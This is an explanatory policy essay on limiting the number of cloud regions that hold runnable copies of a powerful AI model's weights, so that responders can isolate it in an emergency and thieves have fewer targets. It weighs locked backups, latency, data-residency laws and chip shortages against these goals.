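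At level 2, RAND wants developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring. It calls this a prerequisite for many other protections, since a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy. At level 3, developers keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new full copy, and only 20 people can make copies.

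RAND was writing about theft, so its "locations" need not be regions. A serving system that one team manages across 20 regions could arguably count as one location, and isolating one of those regions would achieve no more than before. The approval rule is more useful in an emergency because someone has to decide on every new copy, and the record of those decisions gives responders most of their inventory.

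### What developers and security bodies do now

In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. OpenAI's models and Claude now run on several companies' clouds, although developers have added protections such as Anthropic's limits on outbound data.

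The strictest proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements. It would require every system that reads the weights to be in a "weight enclave", a closed part of the network inside a single facility. A developer could have several enclaves, but no network could connect them directly, and any transfer above an enclave's outbound limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft this doesn't imply endorsement.

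Under this rule, replication lag would depend on courier deliveries. If a developer sent disks to its other enclaves once a week, isolating one facility would leave the others with a version that was out of date by up to a week plus the travel time. The draft acknowledges that training one model across several sites may become infeasible. It suggests that sites could exchange their training adjustments by disk once a day, and requests evidence on whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state.

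In the talk *Security*, Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still keep model weights on their own hardware and laptops, a practice she expects companies to scale back.

Anthropic changed its assessment of isolated networks during 2026. In May, it wrote in its public safety roadmap that early discussions had left it skeptical that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October 19, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to find out how much the security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". These goals concern how well Anthropic protects each environment and barely address how many there should be.

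In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible for the time being, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that operators can now build level 5 sites for running models, using proven technology such as links that carry data in only one direction. Such sites have limited connections and fixed software, so they wouldn't suit a public chatbot, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

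### Limiting the regions that may run a model

A developer can list the regions allowed to hold a runnable copy and name someone in charge of stopping the copy in each. Software has to enforce the list, because serving systems may add copies on their own when demand rises. For example, a key service can release the key to the model's encrypted files only to jobs in listed regions. If automation copies the files to another region, nobody can read them there.

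Confidential computing makes this check harder to fool. Chips with this feature shield data from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement of which hardware and software are in use, so the key service can refuse anything unfamiliar. A white paper by Anthropic and the security company Irregular describes how to use it to protect customers' data, the model's weights, or both. The signature identifies a chip but not its location, so the developer still needs the provider's records to connect the chip to a building. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial chips don't claim to defend against physical attacks.

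When a cloud company runs the copies, the developer has to put the list into their contract and sell the model only through options with a fixed set of regions, which rules out global routing.

A model can launch in a few cloud regions and expand to others later, since cloud providers already add models region by region. This limits where the model runs, but customers anywhere can still call it. Offering the model only to customers in a few countries does not by itself limit where it runs, so there may still be copies all over the world.

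Limiting the number of regions matters most in the first weeks after release, because outsiders often find flaws that the developer's own tests missed. The US government acted against Fable 5 three days after its release. Responders are also far more likely to succeed in cutting off three regions than 20. Developers should therefore add regions when they have learned enough about the model, rather than on a fixed schedule.

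### Backups that survive a disaster but cannot run

Protecting a model against disaster requires stored copies, but they don't have to be runnable. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of losing its files, which is pessimistic for a modern data center. In the middle column below, sites fail independently. The last column adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a single event that destroys every copy, such as a mistaken command or an intruder who controls the account.

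| Copies, each at its own site | Chance of losing all in a year, independent failures | With a shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 0.10% |

Even the middle column overstates the risk if the operator replaces lost copies. With two copies and a week to replace one, the model is lost only if the other site fails during that week. The chance is 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 52, or about 1 in 260,000 per year. A single cause that destroys both copies is the larger worry, and a third copy under the same account hardly reduces that risk. Keeping the second copy under a different account, with different staff and in a distant country, helps more. Nearby countries can be hit together, as when drone attacks damaged both the UAE and Bahrain within a day.

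Two or three stored copies are enough to keep a model from being lost, and the dozens of regions that serve a popular model add almost nothing to that protection. The developer can encrypt the distant backups and keep the keys elsewhere, with people who don't run the storage. After a fire, the keyholders approve releasing the key, and staff load the weights in a region with spare accelerators. Loading takes minutes, so most of the delay comes from the approval. If responders have isolated the serving region on purpose, the keyholders refuse, and the backup remains unreadable.

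Azure and AWS can replicate keys between regions. If this puts a working key in the same region as a backup, the two are no longer separated. A developer should test for this by trying to open the backup with only the permissions available in that region.

The key also needs protection against loss, because the backups are useless without it. A technique that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split a key into five parts, any three of which are enough to rebuild it, so a thief would have to steal three. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of losing a part, the chance of losing three or more is about 1 in 100,000. RAND's level 5 benchmark bars any other way of recovering keys, so a developer that followed it could not recover the key after losing three parts.

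### How far away the model can be

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so it covers 10,000 km and back in 100 milliseconds. Messages between regions can take up to 200 milliseconds because cables take detours and routers add delay.

Yuan and colleagues measured waits of 80 to 810 milliseconds for the first token of an answer to a 1,000-token request. An extra 100 milliseconds more than doubles the shortest wait but adds only 12% to the longest. It adds proportionally less to the time for a complete answer, because the round trip delays the answer only once, before the first token. A model writing 500 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes 10 seconds, so the distance adds 1%. An agent making 200 such calls in a row would lose 20 seconds in a task of more than half an hour.

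A request over a new connection takes longer because a program typically needs two round trips to set up an encrypted connection before it sends the request. If each round trip takes 100 milliseconds, the total is 300. Operators can avoid most of this delay by ending the customer's connection at a nearby server, as Google does, and keeping their own long-distance connections open.

Copies in three regions, for example Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore, would put almost every large city within 10,000 km of one. Distance still matters for voice assistants and for tools that complete code as someone types, but those products often use small models, which a developer could keep running in many regions.

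### Data that has to stay in one place

Some customers must keep data in a particular country or area. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists EU and California privacy laws and US rules on medical records among those that require operators to isolate data and track where it came from. Guo and Tomlinson say operators need to be able to report in detail where data is located.

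Only some of these rules require local processing. EU law lets companies send personal data abroad under certain conditions, while banks and government agencies in the Gulf often have to keep theirs inside the country. Where local processing is required, the country needs at least one runnable copy, because a region needs all the weights to compute an answer. Ten countries with such rules would need ten regions, or 20 if each country wanted a spare.

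A developer can reduce the number of copies of its most capable model by keeping that model in a few regions and offering a smaller one in the others. Some hospitals and banks would then have to do without the best model, or remove personal details from their requests before sending them abroad.

### Finding enough accelerators

Scarce chips are probably the strongest reason to spread a model across regions. Suppose a model needs 100,000 accelerators at its busiest hour, and the provider can free 40,000 in its largest region, 30,000 in the next and 10,000 in each of the others. The developer needs five regions, even if three would be close enough to every user. Guo and Tomlinson give a similar reason for training across several data centers, which is that one site may not have enough power and cooling. They warn that attackers could intercept traffic between the sites.

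The savings often used to argue for spreading copies don't always require many regions. The 40.5% saving that Xia and colleagues found came from serving customers in several time zones with one pool of machines. A pool in three regions can serve the same time zones, as long as the customers accept the distance. Chips in regions that aren't on the list can still run older or smaller models.

In October 2026, Anthropic was short of capacity despite renting from many companies. A strict list would have forced it to turn away customers or slow its research, so this approach may help little.

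### Objections and replies

The table shows what a developer gains and loses by using fewer regions of equal size. The second column gives the capacity needed to serve everyone at the busiest hour after losing one region. The third column assumes that thieves have a 2% chance per year of getting the weights out of each region, and the last column assumes that each cut has a 95% chance of working. Both columns treat these chances as independent.

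| Regions | Capacity needed, as a multiple of peak demand | Chance of theft from at least one | Chance of cutting off all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 4% | 90% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 6% | 86% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 10% | 77% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 18% | 60% |
| 20 | 1.05 | 33% | 36% |

**Outages become larger.** With three regions, a fire that shuts one down removes a third of the service. A model that needs 100,000 accelerators at peak would need 150,000 across three regions to cover the loss of one, compared with about 111,000 across ten. At Xia and colleagues' reserved price, the difference costs about $1.6 billion a year. A developer can avoid much of this cost by moving some customers to a smaller model during an outage, but customers who depend on the larger one would suffer.

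One objection to keeping fewer copies is that the remaining sites attract attackers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes the data centers that train leading models as an "unprecedented concentration of value" that draws capable states. The objection is stronger for sabotage than for theft. A thief needs only one copy, so each extra region gives thieves another chance, and a developer with only three sites can spend more on guarding each. A saboteur would have to destroy every copy to erase the model, which locked backups prevent. But destroying one of three sites can still do great damage to the service.

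A developer that limits how many copies of its model can run may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule for every model above some level of danger would remove this disadvantage among the companies it covers, though not against foreign rivals. The SL5 Task Force instead wants developers to prepare now so that they can switch to security level 5 within six months of deciding to. Preparation costs money but doesn't require a company to turn customers away before the danger is clear.

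Keeping fewer copies of a model delays others from building a comparable one but doesn't stop them, although the delay may be long enough to deal with an emergency. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can centralize weights on secured servers, but not the methods behind them, which exist in code, documents and people's heads. According to figures the paper cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who learned the methods would need an eighth of the original computing power after two years.

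RAND says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. A developer can limit the number of copies only for models whose weights it hasn't released.

### Which models gain most

Keeping fewer copies that can run looks most worthwhile for a powerful model that only the developer's own staff use. They can tolerate 100 milliseconds of delay, no customer's data has to stay in another country, and locked backups protect against disaster. Capacity is the one serious constraint, because research may need a great many chips. Thiergart and colleagues' main example is a company with this kind of model that is close to automating its own AI research and would earn more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. Irregular notes that RAND recommends its two highest security levels for models with dangerous capabilities whose theft would pose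 significant risks.

A new commercial model with strong hacking skills is the next best candidate for a limit on copies, at least for its first weeks. Customers would face longer waits and tighter usage caps, and some could not legally use the model. For an older model that has run in 20 regions for a year without serious trouble, withdrawing most of the copies would have large drawbacks and little benefit, unless someone discovers a new danger in it.
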